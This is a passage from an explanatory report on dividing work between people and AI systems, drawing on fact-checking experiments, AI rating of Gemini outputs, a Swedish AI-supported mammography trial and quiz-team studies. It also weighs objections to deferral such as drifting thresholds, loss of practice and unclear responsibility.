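People did better than the AI when it put the probability that a statement was true between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they still overruled a confident AI too often.

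Participants underused the AI's information mainly because they were overconfident in their own. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave to the AI's information would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier study instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

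About 2,000 other people then tried several arrangements in a second experiment. The times below are averages over all statements, and count zero for those the AI decided:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Person sees the AI's probability every time | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
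| AI decides when confident, person sees its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy beat full assistance by 2.6 points and full automation by 1.6 points, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. It also took less than half as much human time as full assistance. Nearly all the gain came from choosing whether the AI or a person judged each statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no detectable difference, presumably because a probability near 50% tells them little.

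The gain over the AI alone is small for the human time it takes. On 1,000 statements, the best policy produces 16 more right answers and takes people about five and a half hours, or roughly 20 minutes for each extra right answer. That may be worthwhile for a newspaper but not for a website with millions of posts to check.

If a person has to make every decision, the AI's probability is still worth showing, since doing so raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A simpler display with only three values did just as well.

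Better AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points. This prediction is based on how people behaved in 2024, and it may overstate how much they would help, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked were on statements whose official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

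### Checking what an AI has written

AI companies use similar judgements to train and test their models, and they need people to notice when a model's output is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on this task at Google DeepMind. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one.

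The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences produced about 30 more right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only one made people significantly more accurate. It showed them the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

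People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who get a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the AI.

With the evidence and a majority vote on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the increase from 89.3%, because people who had already done the task could take part in this round. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Deferral reached 90.3% accuracy in that round, but the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

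The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain from deferral is probably a little overstated. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact number, since a range of thresholds beat the AI alone.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Both of those studies used online participants. For perceptual tasks in medicine, Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) has the largest result and reports on 105,934 Swedish women.

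In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened to the women in the AI group:

1. The AI gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. On scans with scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the scan first without the marks and then with them.
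4. Radiologists, who could see the risk score, decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The table adds the number of readings and of cancers found at screening from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), and the number found between screenings from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
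| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Compared with the standard of two radiologists per scan, the AI group had a higher detection rate, no more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is augmentation against a demanding standard, but the trial can't show synergy because nobody tested the AI alone.

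#### Why this differs from another opinion

An AI can also give an extra opinion on every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan the AI scored above a set risk level went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything. This gives the radiologists another chance to catch a cancer, but two of them still have to read every scan, and they have more cases to discuss.

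In the Swedish trial, the AI's score determined how much attention each scan received. Lång and colleagues' interim results for about 40,000 women in the AI group show why that saved so much work:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The scans with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Reading all the others a second time would have added nearly 37,000 readings in a group where cancer was rare.

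The score may also have changed how radiologists judged what they saw, as Lång and colleagues intended. They expected radiologists who knew the risk to dismiss fewer cancers on high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, however, radiologists detected fewer cancers with AI support. They read 758 scans, half of them from women with cancer, and detected 75% of the cancers with AI support and 81% without it, although they also raised far fewer false alarms with it. Cancer is much rarer in real screening, so this doesn't contradict the Swedish result, but it does suggest that showing radiologists an AI's findings isn't enough to raise detection. The Swedish trial didn't test the risk scores and the marks separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

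#### What the extra cancers mean

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the standard group, but doctors found only 11 fewer cancers in the AI group afterwards. That drop could be due to chance, since Gommers and colleagues estimate that the later cancer rate was between 35% lower and 18% higher in the AI group than in the standard group.

Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue. Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Early detection can save a woman's life, but treating a cancer that would never have harmed her doesn't help her. The trial measured detection, so it can't show how many women will live longer.

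The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the time saved has to be estimated. Assuming 50 scans an hour, Lång and colleagues estimate that the interim group alone saved one radiologist 4.6 months. But reading screening mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job, so Amdahl's law limits the overall saving here too. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, concludes that halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds.

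### Asking for the human's answer first

A team can also divide the work by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Gor, Sung and colleagues tested this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. The players chose their AI partners from a pool of 16. On one type of question, they agreed on an answer without help. They then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs, and gave a final answer.

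| | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| Players before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The best AI on the team for each question | 77.6% |
| The players or at least one AI, before discussion | 81.2% |
| Players' final answer | 81.7% |

The 77.6% is the score of someone who always knew which AI to trust, since it counts a question as right if either AI answered it correctly. The players beat that score and even slightly exceeded the ceiling of 81.2%, so their discussions must have produced some new right answers. Part of their lead may come from the grading, because human judges checked the players' answers while a program graded the AIs', and a strict program would make the AIs look worse.

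These conditions favoured teamwork. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so the two were less likely to make the same mistakes. Players also got better with experience at choosing between their two AIs when these disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% of the time by the end.

Players also often recognized when they didn't know an answer. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and they then took an AI's answer 96% of the time. Recchia and colleagues think a similar habit explains some earlier successes of human-AI teams. In their reanalysis of one experiment, people may have beaten both the model and unaided humans just by answering the questions they could and accepting the model's answer to the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

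#### Benefits and costs

Every team in the quiz study gave its own answer before seeing the AIs' answers, so the study doesn't show that answering first improved the teams' results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

If people record their answers before they see the AI's, the organisation can measure how often the AI corrects a mistake and how often it spoils a right answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds these two measures into the AI. A person lists the answers they think possible, and the AI replies with its own list. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may leave out a right answer that the person had listed, and another on how often it may fail to supply one that the person had missed. After each case,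 the method compares the lists with the true answer and adjusts how readily the AI includes an answer.

In simulations and an online experiment with picture puzzles, changing the limits changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. The method requires the true answer after each case, so it can't be used in many jobs where people don't learn that answer for years.

Committing first can also make people defend a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues found that teams in the quiz rarely missed a right answer from an AI, but failed to adopt it 64.5% of the time when another AI had repeated the team's own wrong answer. The agreement looked like confirmation, but it could just as easily have been a shared mistake.

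The main drawback of asking first is usually the time it takes, because a person has to work on every case. In the fact-checking experiment, it would have eliminated the saving of more than half the human time. It would also have improved results very little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal formula using both people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have scored 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best deferral policy. Asking first makes more sense when the person may well have information the AI lacks and a mistake would be serious.

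### Objections to deferral

#### Thresholds drift

The right threshold depends on the AI, the people and the mix of cases. Google DeepMind's raters improved by more than 7 points with practice, and replacing GPT-4o with Sol would cut the share of statements that people should check by more than two thirds.

Suppose the company in the first example gets a new version of its AI, which is right on 17 of the 20 least certain cases. If the company keeps sending those cases to a person, who gets 15 right, it will get two fewer right answers in every 100 cases. It won't notice, because nobody now compares the person and the AI on those cases. The company can avoid this if it keeps giving a small random sample of all cases to both the person and the AI, then finds out who was right. Lång and colleagues also consider a monitoring system necessary before hospitals adopt AI.

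People can make some of these adjustments themselves. In another part of the quiz, the AIs could answer without the players' approval, but a team could silence an AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and the teams achieved 79% of the possible gain. Still, 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came later than they should have, often after it had lost the team points.

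#### People lose practice

If the AI handles all the routine cases, people get less practice and may not be able to take over when it fails. None of these deferral experiments lasted long enough to test this. The closest evidence in this area comes from the chess training programme, where students who could look up the best move learned less. Those students were still acquiring the skill, though, and experienced professionals might keep theirs much longer.

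The Swedish trial avoided the most extreme version of the problem because at least one radiologist read nearly every scan. But radiologists still got 44% less practice at reading screening mammograms, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI if studies keep finding it safe. Employers could give people some routine cases to keep them in practice, though this would use up part of the time saved.

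#### Responsibility becomes unclear

When an AI decides a case alone and gets it wrong, no doctor or fact-checker made the mistake. Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists partly because the legal position of an AI that reads scans alone was uncertain. Under the Norwegian workload study's interpretation, the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI decisions in health care, but what the law means by oversight still needs defining.

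One solution is to hold whoever sets the threshold responsible for its consequences. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* shows what that person would have to decide, using 99,489 past screenings in Norway:

| Scans the AI clears alone | Scans radiologists no longer read | Cancers missed, out of 688 found at screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 |
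| Risk scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 |

Moving the cutoff from 5 to 7 would spare radiologists another 15,297 scans, but the AI would miss six more cancers. A health service could publish its choice of cutoff and name the person who made it. A woman whose cancer the AI missed would then know who to hold responsible, but she would have to challenge the policy, because no radiologist had looked at her scan.
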